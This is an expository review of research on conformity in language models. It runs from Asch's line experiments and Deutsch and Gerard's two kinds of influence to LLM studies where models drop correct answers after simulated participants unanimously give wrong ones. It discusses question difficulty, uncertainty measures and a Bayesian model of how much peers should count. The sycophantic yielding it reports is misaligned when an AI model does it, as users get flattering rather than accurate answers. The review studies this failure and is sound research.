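# Question Difficulty and Model Uncertainty as Predictors of Conformity in Language Models

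## Why people yield to a group, and how the question is put to language models

Conformity means changing one's answer towards the answer others have given. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1930s. In the past few years, researchers have begun running the same kind of experiment on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly estimating what should come next. Often, a model answers a question correctly on its own but gives a wrong answer when the researcher repeats the question with a passage in which several other participants have all given that wrong answer.

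A model that switches its answer to match a group may do so for either of two reasons. It may have been unsure of its own answer, in which case several people agreeing on another is a fair reason to reconsider. Or it may tend to agree with whoever is around, however good its own answer was, because its training rewarded agreeable answers. A single switched answer doesn't show which reason applies. Models yield more on hard questions and when they are unsure, which fits the first explanation. They also sometimes yield on questions that they otherwise answer identically every time, and some researchers take this as a sign of a separate mechanism driven by approval. Both explanations, and the terms for them, come from experiments on people in the 1950s, which also show how hard it is to tell the two apart.

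Sycophancy, a related term, means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy. Conformity can also occur when the pressure comes from third parties or when the group is right. A model that drops a wrong answer for a group's correct one, for example, has conformed but has not been sycophantic.

### Asch's line judgments

Most later experiments copy one by Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, who gave the full account in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom for what looked like an eyesight test. They saw a standard line and three comparison lines, one of which matched it, and called out the number of the matching line in the order in which they sat. All but one were working with the experimenter and had rehearsed. The remaining student didn't know this and sat next to last, so he heard almost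 everyone else answer before his turn.

The group made 18 comparisons. The confederates answered six correctly, which kept them believable. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line, whose length was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. They did not argue with the student or look directly at him.

The task was easy. When 37 other students wrote down their judgments alone, they erred on 0.7% of the critical comparisons, and 35 of them made no mistakes. The 123 students who faced the unanimous majority erred on 36.8%. Individuals varied widely, as 29 of the 123 never erred and six erred on all 12 trials. Asch himself stressed that nearly two thirds of the answers stayed correct despite the majority.

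Some of the students' errors differed from the majority's. On trials where the confederates chose the worse of the two wrong lines, about a fifth of the students' errors (50 of 259) were choices of the less wrong line. In all but one of those 50 cases, that line's length was between those of the correct line and the majority's choice. Asch called these errors compromises. They are the reason for defining conformity as movement *towards* the others' answer, though a multiple-choice question seldom offers a model an answer in between.

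Asch interviewed each student straight afterwards and distinguished different ways of yielding. Some had yielded only in their actions. They saw the right line and did not think the group's judgment better than theirs, but they wanted to blend in because standing out seemed to expose some defect in them. Others had yielded in their judgment. They also saw the right line, but concluded that so many people could not be mistaken. One of these, a 20-year-old who erred ten times, claimed not to mind disagreeing and told the interviewer that "it was always a question of accuracy". A very few seemed unaware that they had yielded.

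Many students did not fit neatly into any of these descriptions. One who yielded eight times said he was "visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong", and also that he had not wanted to be the only one disagreeing. Of 54 students whom Asch asked, 70% said that the others had made them doubt their own accuracy. These accounts are recollections, and some students who yielded often denied ever feeling tempted to. Asch could explain those denials only as a lack of candour.

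In one variation of his experiment, Asch had 14 students write their answers down while the majority still spoke aloud, and errors fell to 12.5%. This is what one would expect if part of the pressure came from having to contradict people to their faces. However, the sample was small, and Asch acknowledged that he could not show statistically that the result differed from the main experiment's. The answers were also not fully private, because all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers. The remaining errors could therefore have come from doubt or from expecting someone to check the answers later.

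### Two kinds of influence

Deutsch and Gerard, two psychologists at New York University, worked from the shorter accounts Asch had published before his 1956 monograph. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), they argued that such experiments had lumped different things together as group influence. They defined informational social influence as "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and normative social influence as an influence to conform with another's "positive expectations", meaning expectations that bring good feeling when met and alienation when not met.

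Under informational influence, people yield because they take others' answers as evidence of what is true. Under normative influence, they yield to gain acceptance or avoid disapproval, whatever they believe to be true. Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two usually occur together but can occur separately. A person can say what he disbelieves in order to fit in, and can accept an opponent's word as evidence with no desire to agree with him. They also give an example of informational influence that doesn't involve a group. Someone judges which of two lines is longer, and then a measuring instrument that has always been reliable gives the opposite answer. That may well change the person's mind, even though an instrument can't approve or disapprove of anyone.

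Textbooks usually illustrate informational influence with Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s. A Macmillan textbook describes how people in these experiments tried to judge how far a light was moving and used one another's estimates as information. *Influencing and Conforming*, a BCcampus textbook chapter, adds the usual test for distinguishing informational from normative influence: informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, a real change of opinion that lasts after people leave the group.

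To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard adapted Asch's task and ran it with 101 students. Each student made two series of 18 judgments, one with the lines in view and one from memory, about three seconds after the lines were removed. The others unanimously gave a wrong answer 12 times in each series, so a student could make at most 24 errors by following them.

In the face-to-face version, with three confederates in the room, students made 7.08 such errors on average. In the anonymous version, they sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Lights on a panel, controlled by an assistant, showed what the other three had supposedly chosen. Each student also had reason to think that nobody could tell which answers were his. Students in this version made 5.92 errors on average.

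Anonymity therefore removed a little over one error in seven. Deutsch and Gerard found the difference statistically significant and thought that, if anything, it understated the effect of anonymity, because their questionnaires showed that many students had not grasped that they were anonymous. Most of the yielding remained, and they concluded that it was largely informational, meaning that people still used the others' answers as evidence when there was little pressure to meet anyone's expectations. This conclusion requires a baseline for people judging alone, which they took from Asch's control group, whose members averaged well under one error each. That baseline is probably good enough for lines in view, but they had none for lines judged from memory.

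A further condition kept the partitions and the lights and changed only the instructions. The experimenter told the students that their group was one of 20, and that every member of the five groups with the fewest errors would win a pair of theatre tickets. Errors more than doubled, to 12.47, even though the reward was for accuracy. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned, without prompting, a sense of obligation to the others. Deutsch and Gerard counted the increase as normative because nothing had made the other members' eyesight more trustworthy. That seems right, but the obligation may also have made students who already half believed the others more likely to defer to them, since a mistake could now lose the group its tickets.

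Deutsch and Gerard also had some students write down their own answer before they saw anyone else's. In the anonymous version, writing it on a sheet of paper cut errors from 5.92 to 1.37, while writing it on a pad that the student wiped clean after each trial cut them to 3.90. People are much less likely to change an answer they have already put on record, and this matters for how to set up the experiment with a model.

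### Difficulty, and the importance of being right

If people yield because they are unsure, they should yield more when the task is harder. Asch tested this in a smaller experiment in which 18 students compared a standard line with one other line. Errors rose as the gap between the lines shrank, from about 26% of critical trials at three quarters of an inch to 33% at half an inch and 57% at a quarter of an inch. Students also erred more when the standard line was longer, which makes the same gap relatively smaller.

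Asch found the effect of length puzzling. The differences between his lines were easy to see, and in an ordinary test of perception a small but visible difference seems as certain as a large one. The size of the difference began to matter only when a group contradicted the students. He suggested that clear facts vary in what he called "unquestionability", and that this variation stays hidden until someone questions them. If he was right, researchers who measure certainty before the group speaks may be wrong to treat all certain answers as equally certain.

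Deutsch and Gerard's comparison of memory and sight weakly supports the same conclusion. Students made an average of 2.60 errors from memory and 2.20 with the lines in view. Coleman, Blake and Mouton (1958) studied difficulty directly in *Task Difficulty and Conformity Pressures* and reported that people yielded more to a group as the items grew harder.

Deutsch and Gerard hypothesized that uncertainty about one's own judgment makes a person more susceptible to both informational and normative influence, because someone with little confidence in an answer is also less committed to defending it and more willing to give it up to keep the peace. On this view, either kind of influence could explain why people yield more on harder questions.

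They added the qualification that if a person can see that a task is hard for everybody, the others' answers are poor evidence too and should carry less informational weight. Informational influence depends on how good the others' judgment seems relative to one's own, and a question that is hard for everybody makes both seem less reliable.

To study people's motives for conforming, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, gave some participants stronger incentives to be accurate. They used a modified version of Asch's situation with either an easy or a harder task. The stronger incentives reduced conformity to the confederates' wrong answers on the easy task but increased it on the harder one. A second study found the same increase.

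If people use others as evidence only when their own evidence is poor, a desire to be right should make them conform more on hard tasks and less on easy ones, which is why the reversal is informative. Consulting the group is sensible when the task is hard and the answer matters, even though the group was wrong in this experiment. On an easy task, a person who cares about accuracy can rely on his own eyes. The drop in conformity on the easy task also suggests that some of the ordinary yielding there served a purpose other than accuracy, which mattered less once accuracy was rewarded. The drop does not quite prove this, because an incentive can also make people look more carefully, leaving them with less doubt and so less reason to follow the group.

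### What yielding on an easy task shows

The usual argument is that people conform on easy tasks to gain acceptance or to avoid looking odd. People almost never misjudge Asch's lines when alone, so, the argument goes, they know the answer and have nothing to learn from the group. This reading is supported by the fall in errors when people wrote their answers instead of saying them aloud, and by the students who told Asch that they saw the right line but gave the group's answer anyway.

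The fact that people answer correctly when alone doesn't show that the student has no doubt after hearing the others. Once seven people with normal eyesight have given a different answer, the student has to explain why. The ease of the task makes their answer harder to dismiss as a mistake, since seven people are more likely to all be wrong about a difficult problem than an easy one.

Other people's answers can be strong evidence. If each person has a 0.7% chance of misjudging a pair of lines, the error rate of Asch's control group, and people err independently, the chance that seven others are all wrong is 0.007 to the seventh power, or less than one in a trillion. A student who cared only about accuracy and took the others' answers at face value should conclude that he was the one who was wrong. Deutsch and Gerard similarly argued that a person with his eyes closed might stake his life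 on such a unanimous judgment, and that in the experiment his only reason to doubt it is what he sees.

The calculation depends heavily on the others answering independently. Several students told Asch they suspected the others of following the first speaker, in which case seven answers provide little more evidence than one. A few wondered whether the group was misleading them on purpose. Any realistic chance of either is far larger than a figure like one in a trillion. So the argument shows that a person could yield on an easy task out of concern for the truth, as the 20-year-old in Asch's interviews said he had, but not that yielding was rational.

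The grounds for this dispute were there from the start, in Asch's interviews and in Deutsch and Gerard's result with anonymity, but they faded from the teaching of the subject. Griggs assessed 20 textbooks and found that only one mentioned the interview data, according to The Psychologist. Anyone who learned from the other 19 could easily conclude that yielding on an easy question is normative by definition, an assumption that is no safer for language models than for people.

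### From a classroom to a prompt

In the version for language models, the group exists only as text. The researcher first asks the model a question, often a multiple-choice one, without showing it anyone else's answer. The researcher then asks the question again, adding to the prompt (the text the model receives) a statement that, say, five other participants all chose option B. These are called simulated participants, because the researcher invents them and their answers. Finally, the researcher compares the model's two answers.

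Two figures usually summarise the outcome. The conformity rate is the share of trials in which the model gives the group's answer, and the switch rate is the share in which it leaves its first answer for a newly suggested one. They can differ a good deal, because the conformity rate includes trials in which the model would have given the group's answer anyway. It is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the model answers alone. If a model chooses the wrong option B 30% of the time when alone and 50% of the time after a group has chosen B, its conformity rate is 50%, but the group accounts for only 20 percentage points of that.

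Conformity is in some ways easier to study in language models than in people. Asch compared 123 students who faced a majority with 37 others who did not, because a student's answers in one condition could have influenced the same student's answers in the other. A model ordinarily starts each new conversation with no record of the last, so a researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times, alone and with groups of any size, and measure its uncertainty on that question beforehand.

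That same lack of memory rules out the standard test for informational influence in people, which is whether the new opinion lasts after the group has gone. When the researcher deletes the simulated participants and asks again, the model will answer as it did at first, whatever caused the switch. Asch's interview also has no close equivalent. A model can explain its answer, but it generates the explanation under the same prompt, and the explanation may have little to do with what caused the switch.

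A smaller design difference is whether the model's first answer stays in the conversation when the group's answers are added. Some studies keep it, while others ask the second question in a fresh conversation without it. Keeping it resembles Deutsch and Gerard's use of writing pads, where students had their own answers on paper in front of them. Whether the written answer anchors a model as it did the students needs testing, but the two designs do not measure quite the same thing.

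Researchers who propose that models yield for normative reasons, to gain acceptance or avoid disapproval, mostly have in mind preference training, which rewards answers that human raters, or models of those raters, prefer. If raters tend to prefer agreement, training could leave a model with a tendency to agree regardless of how informative the other party is. This could happen even if the model has no feelings and will never meet the participants again. If this explanation is right, signs of approval or disapproval should change how much the model yields even when the evidence stays the same, and the model should still yield to some extent when it is certain.

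### Difficulty and uncertainty

Testing whether a model yields more when it is uncertain requires a measure of uncertainty. Model uncertainty is how widely a model's probability is spread over the possible answers before it sees anyone else's. Low uncertainty means high confidence. Researchers estimate uncertainty in three main ways, which can give different results.

The most direct measure of a model's uncertainty is the probability it gives to the option it chooses. A model generates text one piece at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece. If the question asks for a single letter, the researcher can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. A model that gives its choice a probability of 0.97 is more confident than one that gives it 0.55. However, developers of commercial models often do not release all of these probabilities. The probabilities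 also apply only to the next piece of text, so they are less helpful when the model writes a page of reasoning before it settles on a letter.

Where probabilities are out of reach, the researcher can ask the same question many times and look at the spread of the answers. The usual summary is entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out repeated answers are. For each distinct answer one takes its share of the total, *p*, and computes

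H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over all the distinct answers. Suppose that a model answers a question 100 times and gives A 90 times and B 10 times. The A answers contribute 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), which is about 0.137, and the B answers contribute 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), about 0.332. The entropy is about 0.47 bits. An even split between two answers gives exactly 1 bit, an even split among four gives 2, and 100 identical answers give zero.

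A question has zero entropy when every sampled answer is the same, but how much certainty this implies depends on the number of samples and the temperature setting. A model that gives one answer 74% of the time will still give it ten times in a row about once in 20 attempts, so ten identical answers are weak evidence of certainty. By the same reasoning, 100 identical answers are consistent with a model that gives that answer about 97% of the time. A model at 97% and one at 99.99% may still respond quite differently to a group, as Asch's students did even though the lines were all plainly different. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each piece of text. At temperature zero, a model almost always repeats its likeliest answer, however narrow the lead, so zero entropy at that setting is almost no evidence of confidence.

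The researcher can also ask the model how confident it is, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100. Stated confidence is easy to collect and works with any model. But the model generates this number as it does any other answer, so the question's wording and habits learned in training can affect it, and it may not match either the probabilities or the spread.

Question difficulty is how often a model, or a set of models, gets a question or subject wrong when answering alone. Measuring it requires knowing the correct answer, while uncertainty depends only on how the probability is spread. The two usually rise together, so it is easy to use one as a stand-in for the other. The following invented figures, for a single model answering a two-option question 100 times, show where this fails.

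| Correct answers out of 100 | Error rate alone | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0 bits |
| 90 | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 50 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 10 | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 0 | 100% | 0 bits |

The error rate rises from the top of the table to the bottom, while entropy rises until the middle and then falls. In the bottom row, the question is as hard as it can be for the model, yet its wrong answers show no uncertainty. This is likely to happen when a question has a popular misconception as an answer, since the misconception may be the answer that appeared most often in the model's training text.

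Difficulty and uncertainty predict different behavior on questions that a model answers confidently but wrongly. If difficulty itself makes a model yield, it should yield most readily on these questions. If it yields because it is uncertain of its own answer, it should keep its wrong answer even when the group is right. A study that sorts questions only by how often models get them wrong will group confident wrong answers with uncertain ones, and will understate any effect of uncertainty.

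## Models yield more on hard questions and when they are unsure

Researchers largely agree that language models give up correct answers under group pressure more often in subjects that are hard for them and on questions where they were already unsure. They disagree about why models yield. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for both patterns in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, and later researchers often start from their results.

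### Zhu and colleagues' experiments

Zhu and colleagues, who published the paper at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tested Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, four small open models from 2024. Each has 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team tested a base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned versions conformed less.

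The questions came from six datasets. Four have correct answers: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from school to professional level; CommonsenseQA; PopQA, which asks factual questions with free-text answers; and an object-counting task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The other two, Politiscale and OpinionsQA, ask for opinions.

Zhu and colleagues first asked each question without a group. They then asked it again in a new prompt, which presented the model as the last of two to ten participants in an experiment and showed all the others giving the same wrong answer. In the basic version, the others gave their choice without reasons. For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues kept only those that the model had answered correctly at first. A wrong first answer could be a falsehood the model had learned or something it had made up for lack of knowledge,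 and they wanted to avoid mixing the two.

They measured the outcome with two shares. Let S be the set of questions they kept and |S| the number of questions in it. For question i, aᵢ is the model's answer when alone, cᵢ is the group's answer, and âᵢ is the model's answer after it has seen the group's. With p participants, the conformity level is

CLₚ = (1/|S|) Σ 1(âᵢ = cᵢ)

and the resistance level is

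RLₚ = (1/|S|) Σ 1(âᵢ = aᵢ)

where 1(…) counts as 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose that a model gives the group's answer on 30 of 100 questions and keeps its own on 60. Its conformity level is 0.30 and its resistance level is 0.60. On the other 10 questions it has moved to some third answer, which happened fairly often on PopQA and object counting. Since the model never starts out with the group's answer on the factual questions, its conformity rate there is also its switch rate.

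Conformity rose and resistance fell as the group grew, on both factual and opinion questions. However, besides adding a group that agrees, the second prompt is longer than the first, describes an experiment, and contains wrong answers. Any of these other differences might confuse a small model. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they drew each participant's wrong answer at random, so that the participants disagreed with one another. Adding more of these participants made little difference to Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU, whereas adding participants who all agreed reduced it greatly.

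The control shows that the model was responding to the agreement and not just to a cluttered prompt. It doesn't show which aspect of the agreement mattered, because a unanimous group also repeats one letter up to nine times. Zhu and colleagues examined which parts of the prompt the model weighted most, suspected that the repetition was influencing it, and tried shorter prompts without the repetition.

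### Two separate results

Zhu and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.777. Squaring this gives 0.60, so accuracy accounts for about 60% of the variation in conformity between subjects. This is a strong relationship, but it comes from only one model.

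For each model, Zhu and colleagues separated the questions on which it never followed the group, however many participants there were, from those on which it did so at least once. They then compared how confident the model had been on each set when it answered alone. On MMLU, where they measured confidence by the probability of the chosen option, initial confidence was higher for the questions on which the model never conformed, with p-values below 0.001.

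They found a similar pattern for Llama 3 on PopQA, where they estimated uncertainty from how consistent repeated answers were. No correct answer survived every group size, so they counted an answer as resistant if it survived groups of up to seven.

A p-value below 0.001 means a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if confidence and conformity were unrelated. It doesn't measure the size of the difference. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and with 4,500 in each group, a gap of less than a tenth of a standard deviation would reach that level. Zhu and colleagues plotted the two distributions but did not report the size of the gap, or how well confidence predicts whether a model will yield on a particular question.

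The direction of the result is unsurprising, because any pressure towards the group's answer would overturn the closest decisions first. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.55 and option B 0.40. If the group's choice of B doubles the odds of B relative to A, B comes out ahead. If the model had started at 0.97 for A and 0.01 for B, the same doubling would leave A far in front. The doubling could come from treating the group as evidence, from a trained tendency to agree, or from seeing the letter B many times, so the result on confidence does little to favour any of these explanations over the others.

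The result on difficulty is harder to interpret because MMLU's subjects differ in many ways. Some require calculation while others require only recall, and the wrong options may be more tempting in some subjects than in others. Any of these differences could affect both how often a model is right and how easily a group changes its answer.

Guessing also contributes to the correlation. If a model answers some four-option questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, and its overall accuracy is *a*, then lucky guesses make up (1 − *a*)/(3*a*) of its correct answers. At 90% accuracy this is under 4%, but at 40% it is half. So even when only correct answers are counted, many of those in a hard subject are guesses, which the model has little basis for maintaining. Part of the apparent effect of difficulty is therefore probably an effect of uncertainty.

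The same filter removes the confident wrong answers that could distinguish the effect of difficulty from that of uncertainty, so Zhu and colleagues' experiments can't show which of the two matters.

### Tasks chosen as certain or uncertain

In *A controlled trial examining Large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* (BMC Psychiatry, 2025), Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o three tasks that they expected to differ in certainty: judging the similarity of circles (high), identifying brain tumours (intermediate) and psychiatric assessment from children's drawings (low). The model answered alone, after five wrong answers from peers, or after a mixture of right and wrong answers. They ran ten trials of each task in each condition, 90 in all. The table gives the model's accuracy.

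| Task | Alone | Five wrong peers | Mixed peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle similarity | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Brain tumours | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Children's drawings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Hadar Shoval and colleagues concluded that conformity grows with diagnostic uncertainty. The middle column fits this, but circles and tumours differ there by a single trial. With ten trials, five correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 19% to 81%. When the peers were mixed, the order of those two tasks reversed. Only the drawings clearly differ from the other tasks, because on them the model went from ten correct answers out of ten to none under both kinds of pressure.

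Uncertainty may not explain even this result. GPT-4o answered every question correctly when alone, so the three tasks were equally easy for it by the usual measure of difficulty. The researchers assigned levels of certainty by kind of task, and the tasks differ in many other ways. The circle task requires comparing shapes, while interpreting a child's drawing requires clinical judgment, where a model may have learned that opinions legitimately differ. Separating the effect of certainty from that of the kind of task would require easier and harder versions of the same task, which Asch created by varying the gap between his lines.

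*Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates certain from uncertain questions more sharply. It introduces CogMir, a set of tests that adapts experiments on human biases for language models, including Asch's conformity experiment. The Asch test uses 100 questions whose answers all seven models knew, such as which country New York is in, and 100 whose answers no model could know, such as what the weather would be on a particular day in 2027. The researchers checked that the models knew the first set of answers by asking each question 50 times and looking for consistent responses.

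Each question had two options, A and B, and the researchers asked it ten times. They told the model in the prompt that it was in a room with seven other people of the same educational background, who had all answered first. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the majority's choice of B.

| Model | Known, all seven agree | Unknown, all seven agree | Unknown, one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
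| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 58.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Claude 2.0 | 5.1 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.0 | 31.2 | 92.9 |

Liu and colleagues reported a drastic increase in conformity on unknown questions. When the group was unanimous, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 clearly showed this increase, and Gemini showed it to a lesser degree. The other four models followed the group in at most 1.2% of cases. In most of the models, conformity on unknown questions became common only when one of the seven others gave the other answer, which is the opposite of what Asch's work would suggest. Liu and colleagues propose that the models treat complete agreement on a wrong answer as a trick, while a little disagreement makes the majority seem genuine. This might be right for known questions,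 but a model can't recognize the group's answer as wrong when the question is about future weather.

The study also did not measure how the models answered the unknown questions without a group. A model that guessed evenly would choose B about half the time, so rates near zero must reflect either a strong preference for A or a reaction against the group. GPT-4 might also have chosen B often without a group.

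It also isn't clear that a model concerned only with accuracy should follow the group here. The seven other people can't know the weather in 2027 either, and Deutsch and Gerard expected others' answers to carry less weight in such situations. On this reasoning, the models that ignored the group were at least as sensible as the ones that followed it. The test covers an extreme kind of uncertainty, so it provides little evidence about ordinary hard questions that a well-informed group could answer.

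### Larger models and later tests

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, chose hard reasoning tasks for their conformity benchmark, BenchForm, because people conform more on difficult tasks. When six others unanimously gave a wrong answer, the largest model in each of five series got wrong between 10.0% and 39.7% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. BenchForm has no matching easy questions, so it cannot test the effect of difficulty.

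The most extensive replication is Hussain and Nielbo's *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (2026). They tested 23 open, instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, GPQA (very hard multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (questions about obscure facts, answered in free text). When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly alone, 54.8% of those in GPQA and 71.0% of those in SimpleQA.

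This is also the order of difficulty. When the models answered alone, their average accuracy was 36.9% on GPQA, 9.4% on SimpleQA, and much higher on MMLU. Comparing MMLU with GPQA better isolates the effect of difficulty, because both are multiple-choice, while SimpleQA offers no answer options.

Hussain and Nielbo also repeated the comparison across MMLU's 57 subjects and found a correlation of −0.92, stronger than Zhu and colleagues' −0.777. They averaged each subject over all 23 models, which largely cancelled out differences between individual models. The correlation therefore describes models in general, and a single model may follow the pattern less closely. Still, it indicates that the original correlation was not limited to Llama 3.

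Comparing subjects doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because subjects may differ in other ways too. Hussain and Nielbo sorted the subjects into 20 where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend on recall. The models were less accurate on the work-it-out subjects when alone (66.0% against 79.2%), and in a sample of questions they also kept fewer of their correct answers under pressure (70.7% against 76.3%). The kind of subject and its difficulty therefore vary together. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any working, which may be why being able to derive an answer in principle did not help them resist pressure.

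Lucky guesses explain some of the yielding. Hussain and Nielbo estimated that guesses made up about 12% of correct answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA. To reduce the influence of guesses, they separated out the answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. Four peers overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the rest.

That contrast partly follows from how Hussain and Nielbo chose the answers, since a model that keeps an answer when one peer disagrees is more likely to keep it when four do, whatever the reason. Still, the contrast shows that guessing can't explain the whole effect, unless models also kept many guesses when the first peer disagreed. Hussain and Nielbo did not save the probabilities that would have let them identify guesses directly.

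Hussain and Nielbo also tested the questions that Zhu and colleagues had dropped, those the model got wrong when answering alone. The peers unanimously gave the correct answer, and the models switched to it on 59.6% of these questions in MMLU, 70.0% in GPQA and 94.3% in SimpleQA. On MMLU, the models were more than twice as likely to give up a wrong answer as a correct one.

We would expect this if models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, but a correct answer may also look more plausible than a wrong one that the researchers assigned by an arbitrary rule. Without the probabilities, we again can't identify the confident errors and check whether the models kept those answers.

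Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether each model conformed more on harder tasks. They gave 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, questions from nine tasks and showed them seven participants who unanimously gave a wrong answer. They counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Because the model's own errors therefore determined which questions were counted, they ranked the tasks for each model by how often the other eleven models failed them. The correlation between this ranking and a ranking of the tasks by how much the model conformed averaged 0.48 (p = 0.002), so a typical model yielded more on the tasks that other models found hard, though there were many exceptions. Asking the models to reason before answering cut their overall conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% but left this correlation about the same, at 0.52.

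One of the nine tasks was a text version of Asch's line judgments, with rows of equals signs in place of lines. People find the original almost effortless, but models with up to 4 billion parameters solved only 48% of the text version, where guessing would give 33%. Models with 27 billion or more solved 96%. Five of the 12 models conformed on this task more than 32% of the time, the conformity rate that Soffer and colleagues take from Asch's 1951 report, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. So the fact that people find a task easy doesn't show whether a model that yields on it knew the answer.

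### Comparisons between models

The evidence that more accurate models conform less is weaker than the evidence that models conform more on harder questions. Among Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, accuracy and conformity correlated at −0.64 on MMLU, −0.49 on GPQA and −0.17 on SimpleQA. Even on MMLU, accuracy accounts for less than half of the variation between models, whose conformity rates ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. A model's resistance also varied between benchmarks. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat was the most resistant model on both multiple-choice sets but gave up 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA.

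Soffer and colleagues found no significant relationship across 12 models when the models answered without reasoning (a rank correlation of −0.45, p = 0.14). This is weak evidence against a link, because with so few models a correlation must reach about 0.59 in either direction to be significant. When the models reasoned first, the correlation strengthened to −0.66 and became significant.

Results on model size also conflict. Weng and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 abandoned 95.3% of its correct answers when a group unanimously gave a wrong one, while the 72-billion version abandoned 28.9%. Hussain and Nielbo found practically no correlation between conformity and the number of parameters a model uses at a time. They compared models from 19 families, which differ in training as well as size, and left out the smallest models, where Weng and colleagues found some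 of the highest conformity rates.

Difficulty may explain why the two results differ. Soffer and colleagues cite Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), who found that larger models conformed less on simple tasks but were as easily swayed as small ones on tasks at the limit of their ability. If so, a larger model is easily swayed on fewer questions, and a test made up of questions that are hard for every model would show little benefit from size.

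### Uncertainty in newer models

Most of these replications vary difficulty, so uncertainty has to be inferred from it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, instead stated the uncertainty in the prompt. They gave each of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, its own clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt gave the reliability of each clue and each adviser as 70% in an investment task, 66.7% in a medical one and 55% in a legal one.

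Zhong and colleagues then estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where a weight of one is what the source's stated reliability justifies. The models gave the advisers too much weight only in the legal task, where the advisers' weight was above 1.55 and the weight of the models' own clue was 0.81. In the other two tasks, the models gave too little weight to both sources.

This fits the idea that uncertainty makes models rely on others, but each level of reliability came with its own subject and wording, so something about the legal task could also be responsible. The models gave the advisers' decisions too much weight in that task, even though the advisers were also least reliable there. Since the prompt supplied all the relevant evidence, the result may not apply to uncertainty about facts a model has learned.

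*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) provides more direct evidence, using pressure from a user who suggested another answer. Average switch rates were 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points higher when models were uncertain than when they were certain. For GPT-5.4, the difference was about 16 points on both business and economics questions.

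## The view that models treat other people's answers as evidence

The simplest explanation for why models yield more when they are unsure is that they use the other participants' answers as evidence. On this view, a model that switches from a right answer to a wrong one has made a reasonable mistake. It had some grounds for its own answer, but the group gave it stronger grounds for another and happened to be wrong. Deutsch and Gerard called this informational influence in people. Researchers can check the idea fairly precisely because they can use probability theory to calculate how much another person's answer should count.

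### How many people should change a model's mind

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and a model that gives A a probability of *p*. The log-odds of A are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

They are zero when the model is evenly split and grow as it becomes more confident in A.

Now suppose that someone else answers B, and that this person is right with probability *q*. If B is correct, the person says B with probability q. If A is correct, the person says B only by mistake, with probability 1 − q. The answer B is therefore q/(1 − q) times as likely to come up when B is correct as when A is. Bayes' rule, which specifies how to revise a probability in light of evidence, divides the odds of A by this ratio. Dividing odds means subtracting logarithms, so each person who answers B takes ln(q/(1 − q)) away from m. If n people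 independently answer B, the log-odds of A become

m − n · ln(q / (1 − q))

and the model should switch when the result is below zero.

For a model that is 55% confident, m is 0.20. A person who is right 70% of the time subtracts 0.85, so one such person is enough. At 99% confidence, m is 4.60. Five such people subtract 4.24, which leaves A slightly ahead, and a sixth puts B ahead. The table gives the number needed at other levels of confidence.

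| Model's confidence in A | People right 60% of the time | People right 70% of the time | People right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 99% | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 18 | 9 | 3 |

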